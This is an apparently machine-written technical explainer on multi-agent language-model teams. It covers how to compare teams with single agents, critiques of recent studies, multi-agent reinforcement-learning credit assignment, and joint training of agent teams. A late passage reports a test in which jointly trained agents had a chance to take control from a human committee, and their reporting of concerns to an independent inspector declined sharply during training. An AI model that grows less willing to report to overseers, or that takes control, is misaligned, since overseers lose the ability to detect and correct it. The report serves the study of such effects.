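Each arrangement should also run every job, since some jobs are much harder than others. Suppose a team solves 60 jobs out of 100 and a single agent solves 50. If each had a different set of 100 jobs, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time if the two were equally good. Now suppose they had the same 100 jobs. Both solved 45 of them, the team alone solved another 15, and the single agent alone solved another 5. The comparison then depends only on the 20 jobs that one solved and the other didn't, and chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 4% of the time.

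Agents' results on the same job also vary between runs, so each job needs several runs. Ten runs make the result for that job more reliable, but they still count as one job.

A comparison should report cost as well as success rate. If the team in this example costs $3 per job and the single agent $1, each solved job costs $5 with the team and $2 with the single agent. The team's ten extra solutions add $200 to the total cost, or $20 each. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much a solved job is worth to the user.

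### A comparison of 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team: an orchestrator with subagents, peers who debate, a hybrid of the two, and independent agents whose answers a program combines. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and most teams had three agents, plus an orchestrator where the design called for one. They tested 260 configurations, each combining one model, one arrangement and one benchmark. The table gives the average share of tasks solved, with the change relative to a single agent in brackets.

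| Benchmark | Tasks | One agent | Orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 50 questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | 63.1% (+80.8%) | 60.9% (+74.5%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100 web searches | 31.8% | 31.9% (+0.2%) | 34.7% (+9.2%) |
| WorkBench | 100 office tasks, such as email and calendars | 62.9% | 62.1% (−1.2%) | 66.4% (+5.6%) |
| PlanCraft | 100 crafting plans in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% (−50.4%) | 33.2% (−41.4%) |
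| SWE-bench Verified | 20 software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% (−3.1%) | 49.4% (−5.4%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 20 command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% (−19.2%) | 32.2% (−6.5%) |

The percentages in brackets are relative, so +80.8% on the finance questions is a gain of 28 percentage points. A finance question is easy to divide among agents, because one can read the news while another reads company filings and a third studies the firm's operations. In PlanCraft, each step uses up items that later steps may need, and every agent has to keep track of what is left. All the teams did worse there, by amounts ranging from 39% for the hybrid to 70% for the independent agents. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, which is little help in predicting the result for any particular job.

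Most of the finance gain came from having several agents work on the question, not from coordinating them. Independent agents, which never exchanged a message, beat the single agent by 57%, about 70% of the orchestrated team's gain. The orchestrator and the peers differed by only about two points.

Repeated attempts by a single agent might have done as much. If the agent solves 34.9% of the questions and its attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts succeeds 1 − 0.651³ = 72% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes, and someone would have to recognize the correct answer. Still, a team should have to outperform a single agent that is given several attempts.

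### Were the budgets equal?

Kim and colleagues report that each trial had the same budget of reasoning tokens, whatever the arrangement. This is hard to reconcile with the step limits in the paper's appendix, which allow a single agent 10 steps, three peers up to 27 between them (three rounds of three steps each), and three subagents up to 45.

The paper describes the teams' overhead as extra tokens and puts it at 285% for an orchestrator, 263% for peers and 515% for a hybrid. These percentages exactly match the increase in turns, from an average of 7.2 for a single agent to 27.7 for an orchestrated team, 26.1 for a team of peers and 44.3 for a hybrid. The single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per token as the orchestrated team, and both solved about 46% of tasks, which implies that the orchestrated team used roughly three times as many tokens.

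The equal budget may have covered only some of the tokens, or it may have been a target that the runs missed. Either way, the study is weak evidence that a team does better for the same money. Its negative results are more convincing, since on PlanCraft the teams apparently did more work and still solved fewer tasks.

### What "error amplification" measures

The study's most quoted figures say that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, peers 7.8 times and an orchestrated team 4.4 times. It is easy to read them as failure rates, but a developer who wants to compare failure rates should calculate

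error ratio = share of tasks the team fails / share of tasks a single agent fails

A ratio below 1 means the team fails less often. The orchestrated team's ratio is 0.369/0.651 = 0.57 on finance and 0.718/0.432 = 1.66 on PlanCraft. The peer team's ratios on the same two benchmarks are 0.60 and 1.55.

None of these ratios is close to 4.4, let alone 17.2. A single agent failed 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.87. The quoted figures come from the text of the agents' logs, which Kim and colleagues call the trace level. A wrong number that three agents repeat can presumably be counted several times in a log, even if a later step corrects it, whereas a failed task is counted only once.

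| Arrangement | Trace-level error amplification | Ratio of average failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Peers | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Orchestrator | 4.4 | 1.01 |

By a third measure in the same paper, teams whose agents communicated made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. The trace-level figures fit the idea that an orchestrator catches some mistakes before they spread. But orchestrated teams didn't fail less often than peer teams overall, so those figures are a poor reason to choose an orchestrator.

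Kim and colleagues also tested whether error amplification predicts success. They fitted a formula that estimates the success rate from the model's ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination. Once the formula included the other measures, error amplification had no clear effect (p = 0.658, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about two times in three). The test could hardly have settled the question, because each arrangement has one fixed value for each coordination measure, such as error amplification or overhead, and with only five arrangements the formula can't reliably separate the measures' effects.

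The evidence is stronger for a related effect. Error amplification seems to do more harm on tasks where a single agent already does well (p = 0.030 after allowing for similarities between results on the same benchmark).

### The 45% rule

The study's best-known advice is that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. It comes from two terms in the formula. Let P be the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average in the data. Adding agents then changes the predicted success in proportion to

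0.040 − 0.236 × P

This is zero at P = 0.17. Adding agents raises the predicted success below that point and lowers it above. Kim and colleagues translate 0.17 into a success rate of about 45%, but the rate should be slightly above 45.5%, the average of the single agents' scores in the table above, because 0.17 is above the average.

The rule is plausible, because a stronger agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker. The whole effect depends on one term (−0.236), whose p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105 once the analysis accounts for the similarity of results on the same benchmark. The single agent's own success rate remains significant after that correction (p = 0.004), with a positive sign. This shows that teams also do well on tasks a single agent finds easy, which is a different claim from the rule.

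Kim, Gu and colleagues report in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the journal version of the paper, that the threshold correctly predicted the effect of teams in 94% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The detailed results list 18 combinations of model and benchmark, and the prediction was correct for 17 of them. In all nine where a single agent solved less than 45% of tasks, at least one of the four kinds of team did better. In eight of the other nine, none did. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench, which solved 65% alone and 70% as a team of peers.

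This is a lenient test, because the best of four teams can beat one agent by luck. Each benchmark had 20 tasks, so one task is worth five percentage points, and three of the nine successes below the threshold had a margin of one task. Kim and colleagues estimate the typical margin of error on one result at about 20 points either way. A lucky run also makes a single agent more likely to score above the threshold and look hard to beat, even if teams are just as good. Repeating the single-agent runs, then using one set to apply the rule and another for the comparison, would remove this bias.

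The rule is still a good way to decide what to test first. If one agent already solves most of a developer's jobs, a better prompt or a stronger model is more promising than a team of agents.

### Picking the best architecture in 87% of cases

Kim and colleagues also report that their formula picks the best of the five arrangements in 87% of the configurations they left out when fitting it. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and a formula based only on the model's ability 54%. But each left-out configuration shares its benchmark and its model with configurations used to fit the formula. The result shows how well the formula predicts missing results on known benchmarks, which is easier than choosing an arrangement for a new kind of job.

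The formula did badly on a tougher test, in which the researchers applied it to three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on the web searches. It predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three, but an orchestrator or a team of peers came first each time. GPT-5.2 scored lower in the hybrid (39%) than alone (45%).

The formula's overall accuracy is also modest. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in success on data it wasn't fitted to. A simpler formula that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the coordination measures and their interactions add almost nothing to its accuracy.

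### How the findings changed between versions

The paper first appeared in December 2025. In January 2026, a Google Research post described 180 configurations and a formula that finds the best arrangement for 87% of "unseen tasks". The later version of the paper added SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which brought the total to 260 configurations. In that version, the 87% referred to held-out configurations. The average effect of a team changed from −3.5% to −0.3%, while the results for finance, web search, office work and planning stayed nearly the same.

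On the original four benchmarks, the overhead of a team seemed to hurt more when agents had many tools (p < 0.001). With all six, this effect shrank to about a fifth of its size and was no longer distinguishable from chance (p = 0.211). The first version also defined error amplification as a ratio of failure rates, which can't produce 17.2. The later version labels that figure as trace-level.

The researchers also changed how they use task complexity. Their later complexity score for each benchmark is partly based on how badly teams did on it, so it can't explain why they did badly. The score is also nearly the same for the finance questions (0.407), where teams did best, and PlanCraft (0.419), where they did worst.

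*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the journal version in 2026 with a new title and narrower claims. Kim and colleagues now call the 45% threshold a practical selection rule "rather than a universal scaling principle", and they recommend the formula for choosing an architecture within a known domain. Most of the models in the study date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. If the rule is right, single agents using the newer models will have crossed the threshold on many of these tasks, although people will probably give them harder work.

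### A manager that can send work back

A comparison of whole architectures can't show which part made the difference. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) isolates one part, a manager's power to reject a subagent's work and demand a revision. The agent teams in the study wrote business reports about 43 gaming laptops from the specifications and customer reviews. A researcher, an analyst, a writer and a critic worked in that order, with a manager passing the work along.

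Two teams reported on each laptop, for a total of 86 runs. The manager in the flat team could comment on work but not reject it, while the manager in the hierarchical team could return work up to twice. For each laptop, the researchers drew the model for each role at random from a pool of five and used the same assignment for both teams, so neither team had a stronger writer. This is the paired design from the 100-job example, applied to reports that have no single correct answer.

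Five language models scored every report from 1 to 5. The flat team averaged 4.715 for usefulness, against 4.621 for the hierarchical team (p = 0.009), and also scored higher on clarity (p = 0.030). The two teams' reports were equally long, but the hierarchical team's contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could". The hierarchical team also used 51.5% more tokens.

Judging from the logs, revision seems to have caused the loss. The hierarchical team's first drafts were indistinguishable from the flat team's reports, and the clarity score was 0.14 points lower for each time the manager sent work back. That association alone could mean only that managers send back the worst drafts. The similarity between the first drafts and the flat team's reports makes it stronger evidence that revision was the cause.

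The differences are small, less than a tenth of a point on average, and the judges were the same five models that wrote the reports. The teams also differed in more than the manager's authority. In the hierarchical team, the manager read everything the team had written and could end the run, while in the flat team it read only the latest piece of work. The flat team's writer never revised its report, even after the critic had commented. So the experiment compares a first draft with a draft that a manager may have sent back, and it provides little evidence about peers who negotiate.

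Agachan and colleagues conclude that this kind of authority helps when the manager can verify the work and hurts when it can only give an opinion. Their data support the second claim. Their only evidence on the first came from laptop specifications, which a program could check, and both teams got nearly all of those right, so there was little room for authority to help. The first claim is still a reasonable guess, because a manager that can run a test can ask for something definite.

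### Settings between an orchestrator and peers

A developer may also wonder whether to choose at all. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen settings, from fully centralized to fully decentralized, with the same five agents and the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B.

At setting 0, one agent plans, picks workers and reviews their results. At setting 1, there is no central planner, and whichever agent holds the task does it, splits it or forwards it to another. In between, a coordinator divides the task and sends each piece at random to the centralized or the decentralized system. Up to 0.5, the pieces are small, and the chance that one goes to the decentralized system is twice the setting. Above 0.5, the pieces are larger, and the chance is one less than twice the setting.

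| Setting | Size of pieces | Chance that a piece goes to the decentralized system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whole task | 0% |
| 0.25 | Small | 50% |
| 0.5 | Small | 100% |
| 0.75 | Larger | 50% |
| 1 | Whole task | 100% |

Just above 0.5 on the scale, almost every piece goes back to the centralized system, though the pieces are now larger, so the scale doesn't move smoothly from one kind of team to the other. A change in score at that point could be due to the size of the pieces or to which system handled them.

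The tests covered reasoning questions, such as competition mathematics, in six combinations of test set and past experience. Most combinations had three complete repeats. The best setting varied between combinations, but in five of the six, at least one intermediate setting had a higher average than both extremes.

Thirteen of the fifteen settings were in the middle, and only two were at the ends. If all fifteen were equally good and chance picked the winner, a middle setting would still win 5.2 times out of six on average. The five wins are therefore no evidence that mixing the two systems helps. A developer who tries many settings should pick the best on one set of jobs, then test it against both ends on new jobs.

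The study also found that scores varied less between runs when the pieces were small. How work was spread among the agents depended more on the kind of question and on what they had learned from earlier tasks than on the setting. None of the fifteen settings used a single agent, so the study can't show whether these questions needed a team.

### Separating the people, the coordination and the algorithm

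Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, argue that most software for agent teams doesn't separate who is on the team, how the members align their work, and which algorithm combines their results. They built a system that lets a developer change each one separately. For example, a team can answer a question by voting, debating or following a plan, with no change to its roles.

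They ran up to six of these algorithms on five benchmarks, with ten tasks for each combination. These are some of the results, next to the best single model on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Voting | Debate | Revising after self-criticism | Planning, then executing | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
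| HumanEval (short programs) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that no algorithm beats the best single model, and the one apparent exception, 0.54 against 0.53, is too small to matter. The baseline is demanding because they identified the best model for each benchmark after seeing the results, and it wasn't always the same model. A developer who has to pick one in advance might do worse. Each benchmark had only ten tasks, so even the gap between 0.60 and 0.90 on GSM8K is three questions. On HumanEval, every algorithm solved every task, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them, although planning was 4.2 times as fast as debate.

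Voting did worse than debate on GSM8K, even though Chen and colleagues' system recommends voting for mathematics, based on earlier research. They therefore treat such recommendations as starting guesses and have a program learn from the quality and cost of past results which algorithm to choose. In a simulation, the program chose correctly 82% of the time. The real tests were too small to show whether it would do as well on actual tasks.

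Their most useful experiment concerns accountability. In each team, at most one agent was accountable for the result. Labeling a different agent accountable changed the score only when the algorithm passed the final work through the accountable agent, because a different model then did that work. They repeated the test three times, and the best choice of accountable agent depended on the family of models in the team. A developer who switches to another company's model should therefore run the comparison again.

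### Where the studies agree and conflict

All four studies find that the best arrangement depends on the task, and Chen and colleagues find that it depends on the model too. Kim and colleagues find less variation between model families in how team structure affects performance, but the best arrangement still differed between families. On the finance questions, an orchestrator more than doubled the average score of the Google and Anthropic models, but raised the OpenAI models' average by only 70%.

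Chen and colleagues' results are also consistent with the 45% rule. Their single models solved at least 90% of the tasks on four of the five benchmarks, and no team improved on them. But ten easy tasks aren't enough to establish where the threshold lies, or whether there is one.

The studies tested different ways of mixing centralized and decentralized coordination, so their results may not conflict. The hybrid in Kim and colleagues' study, which added messages to an orchestrated team, was never clearly the best arrangement and took the most turns. Peng and colleagues' middle settings, which send each piece of work to one system or the other, often performed best. This second kind of mixture requires less coordination, so it may deserve a separate test.

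The papers disagree most about review. Kim and colleagues credit the orchestrator's checks with keeping errors from spreading, while Agachan and colleagues find that a manager's demands for revision make reports worse. Both can be true, because an orchestrator can check the answer to a finance question against a company filing, but most of a business report can't be checked this way. A developer can test this by running the same team twice on each job, once with a manager that can only describe the changes it wants and once with a manager that can send work back only when a test fails.

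## Training agents together so that they can act apart

The comparisons so far left the models unchanged and varied only who exchanges messages and who decides. A developer who can also train the models has another option, which researchers call centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, a program with access to every agent's information adjusts all the agents until their separate choices fit together. At run time, each agent acts only on its own information.

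Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, places this approach between two alternatives. In the first, a central controller also chooses the agents' actions at run time. This requires fast, free and perfect communication, and the number of combined actions the controller has to consider grows exponentially with the number of agents. In the second, each agent learns and acts alone, which requires the fewest assumptions. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term "centralized training for decentralized execution" loosely, to cover training with any information that the agents will lack later, such as one another's policies or an estimate of the whole team's prospects.

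### The formal problem

Researchers usually describe such a team as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it with these parts:

- a set of states, each a complete description of the situation, such as all the code in the calendar application
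- a set of actions for each agent
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and what all the agents do
- private observations, such as the files that one subagent has read
- one reward for the whole team, which depends on the state and on everyone's actions.

An agent's policy is a rule that chooses its next action based on its own observations so far. The problem is to find one policy per agent so that together they maximize the expected reward over a fixed number of steps.

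Bernstein and colleagues proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. A single agent that can't see the whole state has an easier problem, which exact algorithms can solve in exponential time. The problem is harder for a team because the information is divided among the agents.

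The number of possible policies grows quickly with the number of steps and agents. An agent that acts five times, with two possible actions each time and two possible observations in between, can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different histories. It therefore has 2³¹ possible policies, about two billion, and two such agents have 2⁶² pairs of policies. With a sixth step, a single agent has 2⁶³ policies.

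The proof uses a game about tiling a square grid. The environment gives each agent the position of one square, and the agent names a tile for it without knowing the other agent's square. The team loses a point if the two tiles couldn't belong to the same legal tiling. To be sure of never losing a point, the agents need a plan with a legal tile for every square. On a grid with 1,024 squares a side, the environment can give the two positions in only 40 steps, but the plan has to cover more than a million squares. If the agents could tell each other their positions, they would only need to choose two tiles that fit together.

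This result is about finding the best possible plan in the worst case, and some cases are easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem drops to NP-complete if the agents' observations together reveal the whole state and each agent's actions affect only its own part of it. NP-complete problems are still hard, but this is a theoretical reason to give subagents separate files. The learning methods below use trial and error to look for a good plan rather than the best one.

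### Splitting the team's value into parts

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn more reward. Many methods learn an action-value, Q, which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking a given action in a given situation. If several agents learn separately, the reward each can expect from an action keeps changing because the others are learning too. A program could instead learn a Q for every combination of the agents' actions, but ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion combinations.

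Value decomposition avoids this problem by giving each agent its own Q, based on its own history, and having a central program combine these into an estimate for the team. The program compares the estimate with the reward the team received and corrects all the agents' Qs at once. After training, the developer discards the central program, and each agent picks the action for which its own Q is highest.

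This works only if the agents' separate favourites form the team's best combination. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, call this condition Individual-Global-Max. Two earlier methods guarantee it by restricting how the Qs combine:

VDN: Q_team = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_n

QMIX: Q_team never falls when any one agent's Q rises

QMIX allows more complicated combinations than a sum, but each agent's ranking of its own actions still has to be the same whatever the others do. Son and colleagues test both methods on a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C and receive the same reward:

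| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Both agents should choose A. But if they explore by choosing at random, agent 1 earns an average of (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33 when it chooses A and (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4 when it chooses B or C. The same is true of agent 2, so A looks like the worst choice to both.

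A sum can't correct this. The additive estimates closest to the nine rewards are −6.22 when both agents choose A, −4.89 when one does and −3.56 when neither does. In Son and colleagues' test, the agents trained with VDN chose C and B and received a reward of 0. QMIX also failed, because an agent should prefer A when the other chooses A and avoid it otherwise, but QMIX allows each agent only one ranking of its actions. It estimated every combination containing an A at −8.08, including the one whose reward was 8.

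QTRAN, the paper's own method, learns the team's value separately and without restrictions. The sum of the agents' Qs must equal that value only for the best combination, and must not be below it for any other. QTRAN learned a sum of 8.00 for when both agents choose A. For A and B, it learned 6.13 although the true reward is −12, but this overestimate does no harm because both agents still choose A.

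Whether the agents fall into this trap depends on how they explore. If agent 2 chooses A with probability p, agent 1's expected payoff is 20p − 12 for A and −12p for B, so A is better once p exceeds 0.375. Random choice gives p = 0.333, so an agent that expected its partner to choose A slightly more often than that would find the best answer.

### A critic that exists only during training

Another family of methods trains two kinds of network. An actor chooses one agent's actions, and a critic estimates how good the choices were. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the critic can use information from all the agents because the critic is needed only during training. Each actor must rely on its own agent's information.

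MADDPG, from 2017, uses critics that take in all the agents' actions, and it suits actions that are quantities, such as the number of entries the server sends. COMA, from 2018, also divides the credit. It asks how much better the team did than it would have done on average if one agent had chosen differently while the others kept their choices:

credit for agent i = Q(all the actual choices) − average Q over agent i's possible choices

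The average weights each choice by the probability that the agent would have made it. If both agents in the 3×3 game choose at random and both pick A, each gets a credit of 8 − (−5.33) = 13.33. If agent 1 picks A and agent 2 picks B, the team earns −12. Agent 1's credit is −12 − (−4) = −8, and agent 2's is −12 − (−5.33) = −6.67. Both credits are negative because each agent could have avoided the mismatch by switching.

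But a critic with full information doesn't remove the trap. Over agent 2's three equally likely choices, agent 1's average credit for A is (13.33 − 8 − 8)/3 = −0.89, compared with 0.44 for B. The critic has the right value for when both agents choose A, but agent 1's actor can't see what agent 2 is about to do, so early training still pushes it away from A. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of critic in theory and in many test environments, and found that a central critic isn't always better.

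MAPPO (2022) adds a central critic to PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update can change an agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MAPPO as surprisingly competitive with methods designed for teams.

The benchmarks from this period were mostly games and simulations with small networks. In one of Son and colleagues' tests, two or four predators hunted on a grid. The team earned 1 point when at least two caught the prey together and lost 0.5 to 1.5 points when one caught it alone. With four predators and the larger penalties, teams trained with VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey, while those trained with the better of two versions of QTRAN still learned to hunt. These results are old, but teams of language models could also learn to avoid a joint action because failed attempts are heavily penalized.

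### Training an orchestrator to delegate

A language model's work on one task can run to millions of tokens, and the reward may come hours later, so it is much harder to tell which agent deserves credit than in a grid game. Moonshot AI avoided this problem by training only the orchestrator, while the subagents ran on fixed, earlier versions of the model. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report, explains that a correct final answer doesn't mean every subagent worked well, and that training all the agents at once is unstable.

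The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = w₁ × (reward for starting subagents) + w₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

The orchestrator tends to do everything itself unless it is rewarded for starting subagents. That reward alone can lead it to start many subagents that have nothing useful to do, so Moonshot also rewards finished subtasks. During training, Moonshot reduces the weights of both rewards to zero, so that only the quality of the result counts in the end.

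Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start four subagents, which take 9, 10, 12 and 30 steps. The team takes 62 steps in total, of which 31 are critical. Splitting the longest subtask evenly between two subagents would cut the critical steps to 16, but starting a fifth subagent that does no work would leave them at 31.

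On searches for long lists of items, the trained team scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times as fast. The score balances missing items against wrong ones. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of the extra tokens. An orchestrator still runs the team after training, so Moonshot has improved a central decision-maker but hasn't shown that agents can do without one. In May 2026, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* listed no other company that had publicly disclosed training an orchestrator this way.

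### Training the whole team

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained all the agents together. Their 120-billion-parameter model plays every role: a "CEO" agent and up to eight specialists that the CEO hires. The team is a hybrid of orchestrator and peer-to-peer coordination, because the agents also share files and a message board and can read one another's logs.

Each round of training works as follows:

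1. A program draws a task and a maximum number of specialists. In a fifth of the attempts, the agent works alone.
2. The team works until it finishes or time runs out. The limit rises from two hours to just over five during training.
3. The program adds up the rewards that all the agents earned, such as the share of software tests that now pass, and compares the total with those of other attempts at the same task, in groups of 16.
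4. If the team did better than its group, every token that any of its agents wrote becomes more likely. If it did worse, every token becomes less likely.

The method gives a specialist that did nothing useful the same signal as the one that solved the problem, so learning depends on averaging over many attempts. Earlier work had suggested that this could be enough. In StarCraft battles, PPO agents trained only on the team's reward had matched methods built to assign credit. The shared reward alone doesn't favour speed, so the time limit gives the agents a reason to work in parallel. Zarov and colleagues also penalize teams that hire fewer specialists than they are allowed to, so the penalty accounts for some of the hiring.

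After 200 training steps, the average score across the four team sizes tested rose from 46.3% to 51.8% on 16 benchmarks not used in training. With up to eight specialists, the trained model scored 3.6 points higher on average than it did alone, improving on 12 benchmarks and declining on 4. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA built on the same base model, scored 2.7 points lower on average in the same team setup than alone. The trained team's largest gain was on professional tasks that divide easily, where the score rose from 21.4% to 37.0%. On command-line tasks, the score fell from 48.3% to 41.6%.

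Most of the gain came from extra tokens. A single agent made to produce as many output tokens as the team got about four fifths of the gain, and eight agents that worked separately, with a ninth picking the best answer, averaged less than a point below the team. The team's main advantage was speed. It took about a third as long as the single agent with extra tokens and a little over half as long as the separate agents. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from the logs, assuming 50 tokens per second. They didn't train a model to work alone with the same amount of computing, so it is unknown whether joint training was a better use of it.

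Training changed how the teams organized themselves. On tasks that built software from scratch, the share of opening plans that gave each agent a component to write fell from 71% to 36%. The share in which one agent owned the code and others tested or reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. This second kind of plan is close to Yan's single-writer rule, although the reward did not include that rule. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles may partly come from text about human companies in the base model's training data.

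The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate also rose from 10% to nearly 60%. This fits Yan's view that models don't share discoveries because they haven't been trained to.

### Ways to divide the credit

Other researchers do estimate each agent's contribution. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes two such methods. M-GRPO compares the results of teams with different members to estimate what each agent adds, and then compares attempts by the same agent. LLM-MCA uses a language model to judge each agent's contribution from the whole conversation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies COMA's idea to text by estimating how the result would change without one agent's contribution.

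| Method | Who learns | How the credit is divided |
|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2.5* | The orchestrator | The orchestrator gets all of it |
| Zarov and colleagues | All agents, which share one model | Everyone gets the same signal |
| M-GRPO | The main agent and subagents, which can train separately | By comparing teams with different members, then attempts by one agent |
| LLM-MCA | All agents | A language model reads the log and judges |
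| *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization* | All agents | By estimating the result without one agent |

If a team solves six tasks in ten with a reviewer and five in ten without one, the reviewer deserves credit for one task in ten, whereas a shared reward would credit it with all six. Measuring each agent's contribution this way requires rerunning the job without each agent in turn, which multiplies the computation needed for a job that may already take five hours. A language model can judge the contributions from the log instead, but it can be wrong.

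### Strangers and different goals

All these methods assume that the agents share a reward. Training with a shared reward sets the own-task bias λ to 1/2, which a developer can otherwise try to do by instruction. Agents built by different vendors seldom share a reward, and their owners may refuse to pool the data that central training needs. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) notes that central training may be infeasible where privacy matters or no central infrastructure exists.

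Cooperation in training doesn't guarantee cooperation elsewhere either. Zarov and colleagues put eight copies of their model in a stag hunt, a game in which everyone earns more if at least six agents choose the stag, but choosing the hare guarantees a smaller reward. As training went on, the share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. The agents increasingly mentioned the risk that the others wouldn't join in, though their reasoning didn't become more selfish. The same doubt keeps agents from choosing A in the 3×3 game.

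A team's reward can also leave out something the user cares about. In another test, agents had an opportunity to take control from a human committee, and none took it at any stage of training. Early in training, at least one agent in every run reported its concerns to an independent inspector, but from the hundredth step on, this happened in at most 7% of runs. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reports became rare because training never rewarded them, though their experiments can't confirm this.

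Agents that train together also develop conventions that other agents don't share. Zero-shot coordination is the ability to cooperate with a partner one has never trained with. Suppose two subagents must choose the same one of ten data formats. Nine of the formats earn 1 point if both agents choose the same one, and the tenth, a published standard, earns 0.9. Agents that train as a pair will settle on one of the nine by chance. If agents from two such pairs then meet, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would have earned 0.9 by both choosing the standard, which stands out even to agents that haven't trained together.

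Training with many different partners may help agents work with unfamiliar teammates, because it makes arbitrary conventions less useful. In Zarov and colleagues' experiments, each team consisted of copies of one model, so every teammate was familiar. A developer who replaces one specialist with another company's model can't assume that the team will keep habits such as consulting the lead engineer's log.

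### What training can replace

Training can replace messages whose content is predictable, such as which format to use by default or who checks the code, but not messages about something an agent learns only at run time. *QTRAN++* (2020) illustrates this limit with a game that has two equally likely states. Both agents should choose A in one state and B in the other. If neither can see the state, the best they can do is choose A every time, however long they train.

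The model of the server and the client shows how much this matters. Without messages, jointly trained agents can at best match unbiased peers whose messages convey nothing, with a loss of 2δ/(1 + 2δ) per unit of uncertainty. Complete messages would reduce this to 2δ/(1 + 4δ), the unavoidable loss.

| Need for coordination (δ) | Loss after perfect training, without messages | Loss with complete messages |
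|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.143 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.952 | 0.488 |

At δ = 0.1, messages would reduce the loss by only 0.024, so a trained team can reasonably go without them. At δ = 10, they would nearly halve the loss, so the developer should keep the channel open.

Training can also improve the messages themselves. Zarov and colleagues' teams used more computing on communication per hour as training progressed, even though every message took time away from the task. The tokens they used to write and read reviews of one another's work tripled, from about 900 to 2,900 an hour.

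Joint training is worth considering only if a developer has access to the model's weights, many similar tasks and an automatic way to score them. Otherwise, the developer can write a convention into every subagent's instructions. One line telling both agents to choose A solves the 3×3 game, and one telling both subagents to exchange dates as text prevents the empty calendar, even if numbers would have been better.

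## Connecting agents that belong to different organizations

A developer who owns every agent can train them together, write one convention into all their instructions, or put an orchestrator over them. When the agents belong to different companies, no company can do any of this alone. Suppose a chain of clinics buys chairs from a furniture maker, and each company has an agent that arranges the deliveries. The usual delivery is 200 chairs, which is all the clinics' storeroom can hold, but a full truck carries 220. The furniture maker's agent decides how many chairs to load, and the clinics' agent decides how many to make room for.

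### Why there is no orchestrator

An orchestrator would need decision rights over both numbers, but neither company has authority over the other. It would also need information. Cognition's manager can read its child agents' full logs, but the furniture maker won't let a customer read its agent's context window, because the window may contain its costs, its lowest acceptable price and other customers' orders.

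The own-task bias is also close to its maximum of λ = 1. Each agent works for its owner and gives weight to the other company's losses only if they put the next order at risk. In the model of Alonso and colleagues, an orchestrator does better than two such parties once the need for coordination (δ) exceeds about 0.19. The theory therefore favours an orchestrator for most deals in which two companies' decisions have to match, but none exists unless the companies create one.

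The same formulas show what a centre would be worth. Suppose that δ = 1, that λ = 1 for both companies, and that they lose $50,000 a year between them from bad fits and mismatches. Our calculation gives these losses for other arrangements:

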